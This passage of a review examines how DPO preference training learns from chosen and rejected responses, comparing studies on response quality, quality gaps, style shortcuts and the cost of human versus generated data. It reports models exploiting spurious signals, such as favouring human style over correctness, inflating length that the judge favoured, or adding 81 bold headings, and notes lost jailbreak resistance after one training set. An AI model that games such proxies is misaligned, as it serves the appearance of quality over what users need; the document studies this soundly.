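The trained model uses human style 99% of the time and is correct 69% of the time. An incorrect response in human style is 36 times as probable as a correct one in model style. Human style and correctness both end up more common than in the chosen responses, because DPO moves the model both towards the chosen responses and away from the rejected ones.

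The shortcut does not reduce correctness in this ideal result, since the model would also be correct 69% of the time if human style were equally common in chosen and rejected responses. But even at the optimum, the model has learned a style nobody asked for, and it favors that style over correctness whenever it cannot produce both.

The example also complicates Pan and colleagues' interpretation of their formula, which is that the quality of chosen responses matters most. Raising correctness among the chosen responses from 60% to 80% makes the trained model correct 86% of the time, and so does lowering correctness among the rejected responses from 40% to 20%. Pan and colleagues' argument is about changes to rejected responses that involve only features rarely found in chosen responses. If a developer replaces one kind of gibberish with another, the ratio stays low for both and the model avoids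 both. We need their experiments to judge whether real rejected responses resemble those in the example or the gibberish.

The argument that the quality of chosen responses matters is stronger when the model itself writes the rejected responses. If $\beta$ is 1 and the reference model wrote them, $\pi_l$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ cancel, and DPO's optimum is the distribution of chosen responses. Pan and colleagues also consider training in which the current model keeps writing new rejected responses. For small $\beta$, the DPO update is then approximately the SFT update on the chosen responses, plus a weak pull towards the reference model. In the example, a model trained this way would settle near 90% human style and 60% correctness, so mediocre chosen responses do limit it.

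### Which feature the model learns first

Developers seldom set $\beta$ to 1. Pan and colleagues give 0.03 to 0.1 as the usual range, and the exponent $1/\beta$ makes the result very sensitive to this choice. At $\beta = 0.5$, the ideal model in the example is correct 84% of the time. At 0.1, it is correct 99.97% of the time and almost always uses human style. When $\beta$ is small, the ideal model takes every feature that helps predict the label to its limit, even if the feature predicts it only weakly.

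Training normally stops long before it reaches this optimum, where the shortcut would hardly matter. At $\beta = 0.1$, the gap in $s$ between human and model style would have to reach 44, which multiplies the odds by $e^{44}$, a number with 20 digits. The argument that the model learns style at the expense of correctness therefore depends on which feature it learns first.

A simplified model shows why style has the advantage. Suppose training adjusts only two numbers, the reward for human style and the reward for correctness. At the start, every pair has equal weight in the update, and each reward grows in proportion to how much more common its feature is among chosen responses than among rejected ones. The difference is 80 percentage points for style and 20 for correctness, so the reward for style initially grows four times as fast.

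Learning style also slows the learning of correctness. In 81% of the pairs, the chosen response has human style and the rejected one does not. Once the model has fully learned the reward for style, it ranks these pairs correctly with 99% confidence, and DPO gives little weight to pairs the model already ranks correctly. The model must then learn correctness mainly from the 18% of pairs in which both responses have the same style, so the push towards correctness falls to about a fifth of its initial strength. The model would still learn correctness eventually, but if a developer stopped training early, it would have the right style and much less improvement in accuracy.

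Some experiments fit this account. *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) followed a model during training on Anthropic's HH dialogues. Within the first tenth of a pass through the data, its answers became almost twice as long as the SFT model's. By then its win rate had already peaked. A version trained with a length penalty improved steadily and finished with a higher win rate and answers about half as long. The paper suggests that ordinary DPO quickly exploited length, which the evaluator favoured, and failed to learn subtler qualities.

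*Understanding the Learning Dynamics of Alignment with Human Feedback* (2024) studied how easily a model can tell the two sides of a preference apart. It used DPO to train the last layer of a Llama 2 model to say yes to statements that fit a persona and no to those that don't. Statements for and against agreeableness were easy to distinguish, while those for and against total utilitarianism, a theory of ethics, were much closer together. The distance between the two sides strongly influenced the course of training. Human and machine style may likewise be easier to separate than correct and incorrect medical advice, though the study did not test this.

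### Why more data does not remove a shortcut

Random labelling mistakes become less important as a dataset grows, but a consistent difference between sources does not. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, prove this for datasets in which one model writes every chosen response and another writes every rejected one. Let $p_c$ and $p_r$ be how often a stylistic feature, such as bullet points, appears in each model's responses. Someone who saw only that feature, and guessed when both responses or neither had it, would identify the chosen response with probability

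$$\text{Acc} = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lvert p_c - p_r \rvert$$

With the numbers from the example, style alone identifies the chosen response 90% of the time and correctness alone 60%. The formula doesn't include the size of the dataset, so doubling the number of pairs gives the model twice as many examples of the same shortcut.

Averages can hide the problem. Suppose the model behind the chosen responses uses bullet points in 90% of medical answers and 10% of legal ones, while the other model does the reverse. If the dataset has equal numbers of medical and legal answers, both models use bullet points half the time overall, and the formula gives 50%, no better than guessing. Within either subject, however, whether a response uses bullet points identifies the chosen one 90% of the time. A language model can easily distinguish medicine from law, so it can learn a separate shortcut for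 each.

Drawing responses from many models weakens the shortcut, because the model that uses more bullet points then sometimes writes the chosen response and sometimes the rejected one. If style is unrelated to quality across the pool, it no longer helps predict the label. This supports including models of several sizes from the same family, as UltraFeedback does. But if better models generally write longer answers, length still predicts the label however many models the developer adds. Likewise, if specialists write all the chosen responses and crowd workers write all the rejected ones, training teaches the specialists' habits along with their knowledge.

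*Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) describes a second way for DPO to learn irrelevant features, besides the one in the example, where a style is more common among chosen responses. Style and content can also vary together within pairs, so that training attributes some of the preference for content to style. If annotators who remember the bleeding warning also tend to write in full paragraphs, the model may learn to favor paragraphs. Both effects come from the process that produced the data, so even unlimited data from that process would not remove them. *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) points out that a difference in average style affects the model from the first update, and that cancelling this difference leaves the second effect in place.

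### Assumptions behind the DPO result

Pan and colleagues' formula requires the chosen and rejected responses to be independent. That is a reasonable assumption when a person and a model answer the same prompt separately, but not when an annotator edits a model's draft, because the two versions share most of their text. If the annotator only adds a warning about bleeding, for example, the two responses barely differ in style. This is one reason to expect edited pairs to contain fewer shortcuts.

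The formula also holds only if every response has some chance of being rejected. In real datasets, almost every long response appears only once. If that response was chosen, the ratio $\pi_w/\pi_l$ for that exact text is infinite, and the loss keeps falling as the model makes the text more probable relative to the rejected one. In practice, how far the model moves in that direction depends more on the number of training steps than on the formula.

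Pan and colleagues draw another conclusion that depends on treating every response separately: DPO cannot change the probability of a good response missing from the data. Their proof gives each response its own score and updates only the scores of responses in the dataset. Even in that setting, probabilities must add up to one, so raising some of them generally changes the rest. More importantly, a real model uses the same parameters for all responses, so training it to warn about warfarin and ibuprofen may also make it more likely to warn about warfarin and naproxen, a similar painkiller, even if no pair mentions naproxen.

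Shortcuts depend on the same ability to generalise. If each response had a separate score, a model could memorise which texts were chosen but could not learn a preference for human style. Because its parameters are shared across responses, it can carry over both the warning and the style to new prompts, and we can't predict from the formula alone which will carry over better.

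## Experiments that vary response quality

Theory does not settle how much the quality of the chosen response matters compared with the gap in quality between the chosen and rejected responses. A developer should pay for the best writers it can find if the chosen response matters most, but cheap responses may be enough if the gap matters most, because two mediocre answers can then teach a model a good deal as long as one is clearly better. In 2025, two groups tested these positions by applying DPO to the same model and reached opposite conclusions. The model, Tülu-3-8B-SFT, has 8 billion parameters and had gone through SFT but not preference training.

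### Improving one side of the pair

Pan and colleagues took 41,633 prompts from UltraFeedback and 4,603 from Open Assistant, a collection of volunteer-written conversations. They gathered several responses to each prompt, adding some from Mistral models to have enough to compare. They scored every response with a reward model and used the scores to sort five per prompt into tiers: best, high, medium, low and worst.

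They then built two series of datasets. In one, the rejected response always came from the worst tier while the chosen response improved from low to best. In the other, the chosen response always came from the best tier and only the rejected one changed. Their main measure was AlpacaEval 2, in which a language model compares the trained model's answers with those of a reference model. The result is a win rate in per cent, adjusted so that longer answers gain no advantage. Tülu-3-8B-SFT scored 12.7 before DPO. After DPO on UltraFeedback prompts, averaged over three runs, it scored as follows:

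| Chosen tier | Rejected tier | Average gap in reward score | AlpacaEval 2 win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Worst | 3.6 | 25.8 |
| Medium | Worst | 4.4 | 26.7 |
| High | Worst | 5.3 | 30.9 |
| Best | Worst | 7.6 | 36.5 |
| Best | Low | 4.0 | 34.5 |
| Best | Medium | 3.3 | 34.2 |
| Best | High | 2.3 | 33.6 |

Improving the chosen response raised the win rate from 25.8 to 36.5, while changing the rejected one moved it only between 33.6 and 36.5. Improving the chosen response also widens the gap between the two, so the first four rows alone can't show whether the better response or the wider gap raised the win rate. But the best-and-high pairs have the smallest gap in the table, and their win rate is still almost 8 points higher than that of the low-and-worst pairs. Each one-point increase in the chosen response's reward score added about 2.7 points to the win rate, while each one-point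 decrease in the rejected response's score added about 0.5.

Pan and colleagues also held the gap between chosen and rejected responses nearly constant while changing the quality of both. At a gap of about 3.5, raising the average score of the chosen responses by 2.2 increased the win rate by 8.7 points, from 24.3 to 33.0. At a gap of about 1.4, raising that score by 3.0 increased the win rate by 7.1 points, from 21.3 to 28.4. To isolate the effect of the gap, they kept the same chosen responses and replaced the rejected ones. Widening the gap from 1.9 to 3.5 added 1.4 points to the win rate, and widening it from 1.3 to 4.5 added 0.8.

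Another comparison, which was meant to hold the chosen quality constant, gave a larger effect of the gap, 3.0 to 4.6 points. But the chosen responses in the wide-gap datasets scored 0.6 to 1.4 points higher, so some of that effect came from better responses rather than from the gap. The smaller estimates of 0.8 and 1.4 points are more reliable.

In the worked example with human style and correctness, changing the rejected responses helped as much as changing the chosen ones. The experimental results suggest that this is mostly not true of real rejected responses.

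The rejected responses may not be necessary. When Pan and colleagues dropped them and used SFT on only the best UltraFeedback responses, the model scored 35.8, close to the 36.5 from DPO with the worst responses as the rejected ones. DPO scored 37.6 when the model being trained kept writing new rejected responses. On Open Assistant prompts, this last form of DPO scored nearly the same as SFT (19.0 and 18.7), as the theory predicts.

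### Checking the scores and the sources

These experiments use a reward model to define quality, and AlpacaEval uses a language model as its judge. If both models score the same features highly, the benefit of improving the chosen responses will look larger than it is. Benchmarks with fixed answers or rules are less prone to this problem, and they showed a smaller benefit. As the quality of the chosen UltraFeedback responses improved from low to best, accuracy rose from 61.4% to 64.8% on MMLU, which tests general knowledge, and from 79.3% to 80.4% on GSM8K, which tests school mathematics. The score on IFEval, which tests instruction following, rose from 76.5 to 77.4.

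Pan and colleagues' table has exceptions to their description of these improvements as steady on every benchmark. On UltraFeedback, mathematics and instruction-following scores fell when the chosen responses improved from low to medium. On Open Assistant, knowledge scores barely changed until the chosen responses reached the best tier. Every model trained on Open Assistant pairs also followed instructions less well than before training, scoring between 66.5 and 72.7, down from 74.3.

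They also find no steady trend when only the rejected response changes. But on UltraFeedback, scores on AlpacaEval, MMLU and IFEval all fell at each step as the rejected responses got closer in quality to the chosen ones. The effect is small, but its consistency suggests that the gap matters a little.

The tiers may also differ in who wrote the responses. Volunteers wrote the original Open Assistant responses, and Pan and colleagues added responses from Mistral models to the same pool. If the reward model scored the Mistral responses higher, people would have written most of the responses in the lower tiers and Mistral models most of those in the higher tiers. A model trained on a higher tier would then learn Mistral's style along with any improvement in quality. Pan and colleagues don't break down the tiers by source, so we can't rule out this explanation for the Open Assistant results.

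The comparisons with matched gaps are safer, because Pan and colleagues derived them from the original UltraFeedback data, in which models wrote every response. Stronger models probably wrote more of the high-scoring responses, but UltraFeedback's models are too varied for a single style to identify those responses, so quality is the likelier explanation, at least as measured by the reward model. Pan and colleagues also checked their choice of scorer on 10,000 prompts where the reward model and a language-model judge ranked the responses differently. DPO gave better results with the reward model's choices than with the judge's.

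### Learning from two weak responses

Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) take the opposite position in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*. They propose that a model can learn from the difference between two responses even when both are worse than what it can already write. They predict that SFT on the better response will harm the model or at best do nothing, while preference training on the pair will improve it beyond the quality of that response.

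Geng and colleagues first removed from UltraFeedback every response by a model that users of a public ranking site had rated close to or above Llama-3.2-3B. This excluded GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo and left Vicuna-33B, from 2023, as the strongest model. They then trained the larger Llama-3.1-8B on the remaining data. Its average over eight benchmarks was 63.9 before training. SFT on the chosen responses lowered this to 56.1, while DPO on the same pairs raised it to 64.5. Llama-3.2-3B went from 57.8 to 54.0 with SFT and to 59.0 with DPO.

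Scores fell sharply under SFT because the model learned to imitate weaker models. The larger model gained only 0.6 points under DPO, and the researchers tried eight combinations of training settings to get that gain. This result is stronger evidence that weak pairs do no harm under DPO than that they help much.

A simpler experiment isolates the mechanism. Geng and colleagues defined quality as the number of bold headings in a response, which software can count and adjust exactly. Asked to include bold sections, Llama-3.2-3B produced 5.9 on average. They then trained it on responses with fixed numbers of headings:

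| Training | Chosen response | Rejected response | Headings after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 5.9 |
| SFT | 3 headings | – | 4.4 |
| SFT | 2 headings | – | 2.9 |
| DPO | 3 headings | 2 headings | 81.1 |
| DPO | 2 headings | 3 headings | 1.1 |
| DPO | 3 headings | 3 headings | 6.1 |

SFT pulled the model towards the number of headings in its examples. DPO taught the model that more headings are better, and it went far beyond the data, eventually putting almost every word in bold. No response in the dataset had more than three headings, so the model must have extrapolated from the difference between the chosen and rejected responses.

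The result also shows the danger of learning from differences alone. Eighty-one headings are useless to a reader, but nothing in the pairs indicated when to stop adding them. If careful annotators' answers about warfarin have one more caveat than careless annotators' answers, a model might likewise learn to add dozens of caveats, making the warning about bleeding hard to find.

To test a broader kind of quality, Geng and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B answer 50,000 prompts and paired each answer with one from a 3-billion-parameter model in the same family. They always labeled the larger model's answer as chosen, so training that model on these pairs never showed it a chosen response better than it could already write. DPO on the pairs raised its average score from 63.9 to 64.3, while SFT on its own answers lowered the average to 62.7 and DPO with the labels reversed lowered it to 63.2. The differences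 are small but all in the predicted direction, and the reversed-label result shows that the gain did not come from DPO training regardless of which answer was chosen.

### Matching Tülu 3 with small models

The finished Tülu 3 model was trained on preference pairs that came from strong models, with GPT-4o as the judge. In the most practical test, Geng and colleagues replaced this data. They kept the prompts but had Qwen2.5-3B write every chosen response and Qwen2.5-1.5B every rejected one. They counted the larger model's response as better without having the pairs judged, and in a later check GPT-4o agreed with this rule 80.5% of the time.

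Tülu-3-8B-SFT averaged 57.2 over 11 benchmarks before preference training. It reached 63.4 with Geng and colleagues' low-cost preference pairs and 63.0 with the original Tülu 3 data. GPT-4o rated the chosen responses on a scale from 1 to 5, and the low-cost ones averaged 3.98 while the original ones averaged 4.44, so better chosen responses brought no visible advantage. Geng and colleagues reported the best of several runs for their data, but Tülu 3's developers had also picked their best run. The low-cost pairs also worked on OLMo-2-7B, which rose from 50.0 to 55.0 with them and to 54.8 with its developers' data.

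The average does not include safety, which got worse after training on the Qwen2.5 pairs. The model's score on six safety tests, where higher is better, fell from 93.2 to 85.5, compared with 87.3 for the original Tülu 3 data. Most of the loss was in resistance to jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. The labels favored Qwen2.5-3B's answers, which were better on average, but that model is easier to jailbreak than the 1.5B version. Geng and colleagues suspect that the trained model learned this difference too.

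### Why the difference can point the right way

Geng and colleagues also prove a version of their claim for logistic regression, a simple method that classifies an input by adding up its features with different weights. Suppose the right answers come from an ideal set of weights, $\theta^*$. With inputs drawn from a symmetrical bell-shaped distribution, a classifier's accuracy depends only on the angle between its weights and $\theta^*$. If $\alpha$ is the cosine of that angle, then

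$$\text{accuracy} = 1 - \frac{1}{\pi}\arccos \alpha$$

A student classifier, with cosine $\alpha_0$, learns from two teachers. The better teacher supplies the chosen answer to each question and the worse teacher supplies the rejected one. Training raises the probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one. When the teachers agree, these two pushes cancel, so the student learns only from their disagreements. Averaged over all questions, the student's weights move in the direction

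$$v = \frac{\theta_c}{\lVert\theta_c\rVert} - \frac{\theta_r}{\lVert\theta_r\rVert}$$

where $\theta_c$ and $\theta_r$ are the weights of the better and the worse teacher. The part of $v$ that points towards $\theta^*$ has length $\alpha_c - \alpha_r$, the difference between the teachers' cosines. It is positive whenever the better teacher is more accurate, even if both are worse than the student.

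The rest of $v$ comes from the teachers' errors and might make the student's own errors worse. Let $e_0$, $e_c$ and $e_r$ be the erroneous parts of the student's and the teachers' weights, after scaling each set of weights to length one. Training initially improves the student if

$$(\alpha_c - \alpha_r)(1 - \alpha_0^2) > \alpha_0\, \langle e_0,\; e_c - e_r \rangle$$

The left side is the useful signal, and the right side measures how closely the difference between the teachers' errors lines up with the student's errors. When there are thousands of features, two unrelated sets of errors almost never line up, so the right side is close to zero. Geng and colleagues give the example of a student that is 80% accurate and teachers that are 70% and 60% accurate. With more than 2,000 features, at least 90% of randomly drawn pairs of such teachers can improve the student.

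However, the improvement may be tiny. If all three sets of errors are unrelated, the student in this example can rise only from 80% to about 80.2% under the same geometry. If training continues long after that, the student ends up following $v$ alone and its accuracy falls to about 57%, below both teachers. The theorem therefore depends on stopping training at the right time.

Teachers who make similar errors are much more useful. If the two teachers' errors point in the same direction and are unrelated to the student's, most of the teachers' errors cancel in the subtraction, and the student can reach about 87%. A majority vote doesn't remove shared errors, but they do little harm here. If both teachers wrongly believe that taking ibuprofen with food makes it safe to combine with warfarin, that belief doesn't distinguish the chosen response from the rejected one.

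This may help explain why two Qwen models of different sizes make such a good pair, since models from one family probably share many faults. But Geng and colleagues did not compare pairs from one family with equally good pairs from two different families, and a language model is far more complicated than this classifier.

### Where the two results meet

The two positions conflict less than they seem to. Geng and colleagues made all 21 possible pairings of seven Qwen models, ranging from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, and always labelled the larger model's response as the preferred one. GPT-4o scored samples of each model's responses from 1 to 5. Benchmark results improved as the average gap between the paired models' scores grew to about 0.55, then levelled off.

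The quality of the chosen responses also mattered, up to a point. Tülu-3-8B-SFT, which averages 57.2 on the benchmarks, gained only 2.1 points when the chosen responses came from Qwen2.5-1.5B, which averages 45.8. That was less than the size of the gap would predict. When they came from Qwen2.5-3B, which averages 57.5, the gain was close to the maximum, and using much larger models added little. SFT, by contrast, helped only when the responses came from models stronger than Tülu, and it helped more as those models got stronger.

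DPO therefore seems to need chosen responses that are not much worse than what the model can already write. Below that level, better chosen responses help a lot. Above it, the gap between chosen and rejected responses matters more, until widening it also stops helping. The two sets of results are consistent if many of Pan and colleagues' lower-tier responses were worse than what Tülu-3-8B-SFT can write. That is plausible, because most of the models behind the original UltraFeedback date from 2023 or earlier. But Pan and colleagues did not score Tülu's own answers with their reward model, so we don't know where the threshold falls among their tiers.

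The top results fit this account. Pan and colleagues' best pairs brought Tülu to 36.5 on AlpacaEval, and Geng and colleagues' inexpensive pairs brought it to 36.1. The two groups ran the benchmark with somewhat different settings, but the similar scores suggest that both datasets were already good enough that improving them further would help little.

The gaps are harder to compare because one group measured them with a reward model and the other with GPT-4o ratings on a five-point scale. Pan and colleagues found that widening the gaps changed little, which would be expected if most of their gaps were already past the point where gains level off. They also rely mainly on AlpacaEval, which rewards good conversational answers, while Geng and colleagues average 11 benchmarks that mostly have fixed answers.

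DPO made Tülu worse when the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote the chosen responses and the 14- or 32-billion-parameter one wrote the rejected ones. This result fits neither position, because these pairs had the best chosen responses available and a positive quality gap. Both responses became less probable during training, which can happen because the DPO loss depends only on how probable they are relative to each other. Geng and colleagues suggest that this is especially harmful when both responses are much better than the model's own, because the model then learns to avoid good answers.

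### A third set of experiments

*AIR* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used the same Tülu model, and its results support parts of both positions. Seventeen open models supplied responses, and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model scored them from 0 to 9. With the distribution of score gaps between chosen and rejected responses held constant, training on pairs whose chosen response scored at least 8 gave a benchmark average 9.35 points higher than training on pairs whose chosen response scored 6 or less. This agrees with Pan and colleagues.

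A medium gap worked best. Pairs 2 or 3 points apart gave results 1.29 points higher than pairs only 1 point apart, and 5.42 higher than pairs at least 4 apart. Geng and colleagues found that gains level off as the gap grows, but not that they reverse. The findings may differ because some of the apparent harm from large gaps comes from the prompts. Geng and colleagues widened the gap by changing the models, whereas He and colleagues sorted pairs by score, and a gap of 4 can occur only on prompts where some model did badly. In a separate test, He and colleagues found that prompts on which models' scores varied least made the best training data.

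He and colleagues also added their improvements one at a time to a dataset of 14,000 pairs. Moderate gaps raised the average by 0.45 points, and higher-scoring responses raised it by a further 1.36. Response quality again contributed more, though the order of the steps could affect these numbers.

Their most relevant experiment for datasets that combine sources varied only which source supplied the chosen responses. Half of all responses came from the Tülu model itself and half from other models. The average score over three benchmarks was 29.4 when either source could supply the chosen response and 23.4 when Tülu's responses were always chosen. When the other models' responses were always chosen, the average was 15.9, slightly below the 16.9 that Tülu scores without preference training.

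He and colleagues think the model learned to recognise its own style instead of judging quality, which is the shortcut that theory predicts when a response's source reveals its label. In the last arrangement, DPO also pushes the model away from its normal way of writing.

Pan and colleagues used a similar setup, always rejecting the Tülu model's own answers, and saw no such collapse. But they had the model write new rejected answers throughout training. When the model dropped a habit, the habit also disappeared from the rejected answers, so DPO stopped pushing against it. With a fixed set of rejected answers, DPO keeps pushing against the habit after the model has dropped it. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, but it suggests that developers who always prefer other writers' text to a model's should at least keep generating new rejected answers from the current model.

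### Prompts that limit both responses

A poor response can be the fault of the prompt rather than the writer. A pharmacist who is asked "Can I take it with ibuprofen?" without knowing what "it" is can only guess or ask. In *Instruction Quality Matters*, Lee, Lee and Chang (2026) sorted 1,500 UltraFeedback prompts by clarity, completeness and similar criteria, had a Llama model answer each one repeatedly, and scored the answers with a reward model. Poor prompts lowered the scores of both the best and the worst answers, so generating more answers and keeping the best one did not make up for a poor prompt.

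They then repaired prompts before collecting responses. The model being trained answered each prompt twice. If the lower-scoring answer fell below a threshold, GPT-4o assessed the prompt against seven criteria and rewrote it, up to three times. DPO on 32,000 prompts raised a Llama-3-8B model's length-adjusted AlpacaEval score from 7.5 to 11.9 with the original wording and to 18.8 with the repaired prompts. Filtering the original data instead of repairing it gave only 9.0, possibly because filtering also shrank the dataset.

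Several details suggest that repair helps less than the 6.9-point gain implies. The same reward model selected the prompts for repair and labelled the pairs. When a different reward model labelled the pairs, repair raised the win rate only from 11.7 to 13.9. For Mistral-7B, the gain was 1.7 points even with the original reward model. People who checked the rewritten prompts judged that only 88.4% kept the original task.

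Still, the study complicates every comparison that sorts pairs by score, including the one by He and colleagues, because high-scoring pairs may have clearer prompts. This is less of a problem for Pan and colleagues' tiers, which rank different responses to the same prompt. A developer who compares annotators' average scores without giving them the same prompts may also drop a good writer who happened to get vague questions.

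### From generated responses to human writing

Models scored the responses in these experiments and wrote nearly all of them. None of the researchers asked people of known skill to answer the same prompts and then trained a separate model on each person's work. Pan and colleagues' experiment on Open Assistant data came closest. Improving the chosen response raised the AlpacaEval win rate from 15.2 to 20.9, about half the gain on UltraFeedback, but the Open Assistant dataset had only a ninth as many prompts, and some of its responses came from Mistral.

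One further test used human labels rather than human writing. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment Data Map for Efficient Preference Data Selection and Diagnosis*, selected the third of a dataset whose responses had high average scores and varied little. They trained a Llama-3-8B model on UltraFeedback using SimPO, a relative of DPO that needs no reference model. The model's win rate on AlpacaEval was 25.2 with the selected third, compared with 17.5 with the full dataset and 4.9 with a random third. With DPO, the selected third did only about as well as the full dataset.

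They repeated the test on Preference-Dissection, a dataset of response pairs labelled by people. The model scored 4.0 before training. It scored 4.8 when trained with SimPO on pairs selected the same way, 4.7 when trained on the full dataset and 4.2 when trained on a random third. Since even the full dataset hardly improved the model, this test can't show whether selecting better responses matters less when people supply the labels.

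The threshold that Geng and colleagues found probably applies to human writing too, because it concerns the quality of a response relative to the model being trained. It also means that a given writer becomes less useful as models improve. An answer that one of OpenAI's contractors wrote in 2022 could be much better than anything the model of the time could write, but might be worse than what a 2026 model writes. SFT on that answer would then make the newer model worse, but the answer could still be useful when paired with a clearly inferior response, at least in a subject where the writer isn't far behind the model.

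The choice of the inferior response could matter more when people write the responses than when models do. Two sizes of Qwen probably share most of their habits, so they differ mainly in quality. A pharmacist and a student doing piecework also differ in their habits, and DPO would teach those differences too. Edited pairs should avoid much of this problem. Geng and colleagues suggest collecting light human edits of weak model responses, but they did not test this.

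## Experiments that mix human and generated data

One human-labelled example costs as much as dozens of generated ones, so a test that uses equal numbers of each can't show which is the better value. Banerjee and colleagues instead compared the two sources at equal spending. They took three base models that had been pre-trained but not aligned (Olmo-3-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B) and trained them on two tasks, answering requests helpfully and summarising Reddit posts. Four of the six datasets contained human preferences: HelpSteer3-Preference, SHP and HH-RLHF for helpfulness, and TL;DR, OpenAI's set of summary comparisons, for summarisation. Banerjee and colleagues generated the other two, one for each task.

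The researchers spent between $100 and $1,000 on each source, and also tried spending $13,000 on human data. They trained every model with SFT and then DPO. For each of 2,048 test prompts, a judge model, gpt-oss-20b, compared the trained model's response with the preferred response already in the test set. The win rate is the share of comparisons that the trained model won.

### What an example costs

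The human price of $1.30 per example comes from a 2022 Anthropic project that paid crowd workers at least $60,000 for about 39,000 to 45,000 examples. Those workers were trying to provoke harmful replies from a model rather than comparing two answers. A HelpSteer3-Preference pair probably cost more than $1.30, because three to five people annotated each one.

Banerjee and colleagues estimated the cost of generated data by counting tokens and applying commercial prices. Their 105,128 helpfulness pairs cost $1,068, or about $0.01 each, and summarisation pairs cost about $0.02 each. At these prices, a human example costs about 130 times as much as a generated one for helpfulness and 70 times as much for summarisation.

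These ratios depend heavily on how the developer labels the generated pairs. Generating all the helpfulness conversations cost only $15.56, and nearly all the remaining cost came from having a judge model vote 32 times on each pair. On average, 92% of the judge's votes matched the majority. A developer who used only one vote would pay about $0.0005 per pair, which would raise the ratio to nearly 3,000 to 1.

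Human-annotated pairs could also cost much less. *Skywork-Reward-V2* puts the cost of an annotated pair at $0.10 to $0.70, 10 to 70 times the price of a generated helpfulness pair.

### Early gains and late gains

For $100, a developer can buy 76 human-labelled pairs or about 9,800 generated helpfulness pairs. With generated data, the models made most of their progress within the first few hundred dollars. Llama and Qwen then levelled off, but Olmo got worse. At $1,000, its win rate had fallen from 87.6% to 79.4%, and the share of its answers that stopped mid-sentence had risen from 5.5% to 17.5%. Banerjee and colleagues suspect that the models had nothing new left to learn from the data, since a single 8-billion-parameter model had written all of it.

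HelpSteer3-Preference showed the opposite pattern. Training on up to $1,000 of its data (769 pairs) barely improved the models. With $13,000 of data (10,000 pairs), Llama and Qwen beat their best results from generated data, but Olmo did not. In summarisation, human data never matched generated data for any of the models. Small amounts of human data also did harm. Qwen won 41% of comparisons before training, but only 20% after training on 230 human examples. It needed about 6,000 examples to return to its original win rate, and reached 53% with 12,000.

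The small human datasets also gave the models very little training. Banerjee and colleagues used the same settings throughout, with batches of 16 examples and two passes through the data. A model trained on 76 examples therefore received only about ten updates in each stage, while one trained on $1,000 of generated pairs received more than 12,000. A developer with so few examples could make more passes through them, but the experiment doesn't show how much that would help.

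The late gains and higher ceiling from HelpSteer3-Preference may come from better responses rather than better human labels. Wang, Zeng and colleagues report that 17 models wrote the dataset's responses, some of them far larger than the single model used to produce the generated set.

The helpfulness test also favoured the generated data because both were based on HH-RLHF. Banerjee and colleagues showed the generator a sample conversation from that dataset and filtered the results to similar lengths, and the test used prompts and reference answers from the same dataset. HelpSteer3-Preference examples are about six times as long as those in HH-RLHF, so models trained on them had learned a format the test did not use.

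The conclusion about budgets also depends on the assumed price. It held when Banerjee and colleagues varied the price of a human-labelled pair between $1.00 and $1.60. But at Skywork's lowest price of $0.10, 10,000 human-labelled pairs would cost $1,000, the same as the largest budget for generated data. At that budget, human data would be the better buy on helpfulness for two of the three models.

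### Human and AI labels on the same responses

In *The Paradox of Preference*, Devanathan, Nathan and Kumar (2024) tested what human labels contribute by keeping the responses the same and changing only who labeled them. They trained Zephyr-7B separately on human and GPT-4-Turbo labels and scored the results on MT-Bench, where GPT-4 marks answers out of 10. With DPO, the model scored 6.99 after training on GPT-4-Turbo's labels and 6.72 after training on human labels, compared with 6.75 before training. With IPO, a variant of DPO meant to resist overfitting, human labels did better (5.48 against 5.13), but both models scored well below the starting point.

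GPT-4 might favour a model trained on labels from GPT-4-Turbo, a related model, so three people compared 160 pairs of answers from the two DPO models without knowing which model wrote which answer. The model trained on GPT-4-Turbo's labels won 63 comparisons and the other won 46, with 51 ties. If the models were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large more than one time in ten.

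Devanathan and colleagues also swapped the chosen and rejected responses in half of the pairs, which leaves labels that carry no information. The scores hardly changed, at 7.08 with GPT-4-Turbo's labels and 6.70 with human labels. Because the set-up can't detect useless labels, it can't show which of two sets of labels is better. Tuning DPO's $\beta$ raised the score with human labels to 7.18, a larger change than switching labellers made.

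Developers can also combine human and AI labels. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) considers a small set of human labels alongside a larger set of AI labels. Correcting the AI labels for bias gave better results than pooling the two sets.

### A human dataset that made models worse

SHP is the only helpfulness dataset in Banerjee and colleagues' study that contains responses written by people. It also had the worst results, and models trained on it scored lower than their untrained versions in all three model families.

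SHP's preference labels come from Reddit scores. One comment counts as better than another if it was posted later and still got a higher score. People also upvote jokes and comments they see first, so a high score doesn't always mean a helpful answer. Banerjee and colleagues tried to clean the data by keeping only four question-and-answer forums, on academia, baking, engineering and philosophy. They took one pair from each post and required the winner to have more than twice the loser's score. These steps did not close the gap with HelpSteer3-Preference for any model.

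They conclude that the preference signal is probably at fault, not the topics. But they also mention another possible cause, which their cleaning did not address. SFT on the winning comments teaches a model to write like a Reddit commenter, and the judge compares its answers with a chatbot's. The model could therefore lose even if every vote had picked the better comment. Rewriting the comments as chatbot answers before training would help separate the two explanations.

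### Mixing at a fixed budget

Because human examples cost so much more, a budget split evenly between the sources buys almost nothing but generated data. If a developer spends a share $\alpha$ of the budget on human examples, which cost $c_h$ each, and the rest on generated ones at $c_g$, the numbers of examples are in the ratio

$$\frac{n_h}{n_g} = \frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\cdot\frac{c_g}{c_h}$$

When a human example costs 130 times as much as a generated one, spending 90% of the money on human data still buys 14 generated examples for each human one. Banerjee and colleagues therefore tested only splits with 95% to 99% of the money going to human data, on a total budget of $13,000. Human examples made up 13% to 44% of the helpfulness mixtures and 22% to 60% of the summarisation mixtures.

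The mixtures almost always did worse than the better of the two pure sources, and sometimes worse than both. For Llama-3.1-8B on summarisation, models trained on the mixtures won 52–56% of comparisons, against 59% for human data alone and 72% for generated data alone. The 72% is the best result from generated-data budgets of $1,000 or less, while the mixtures cost $13,000.

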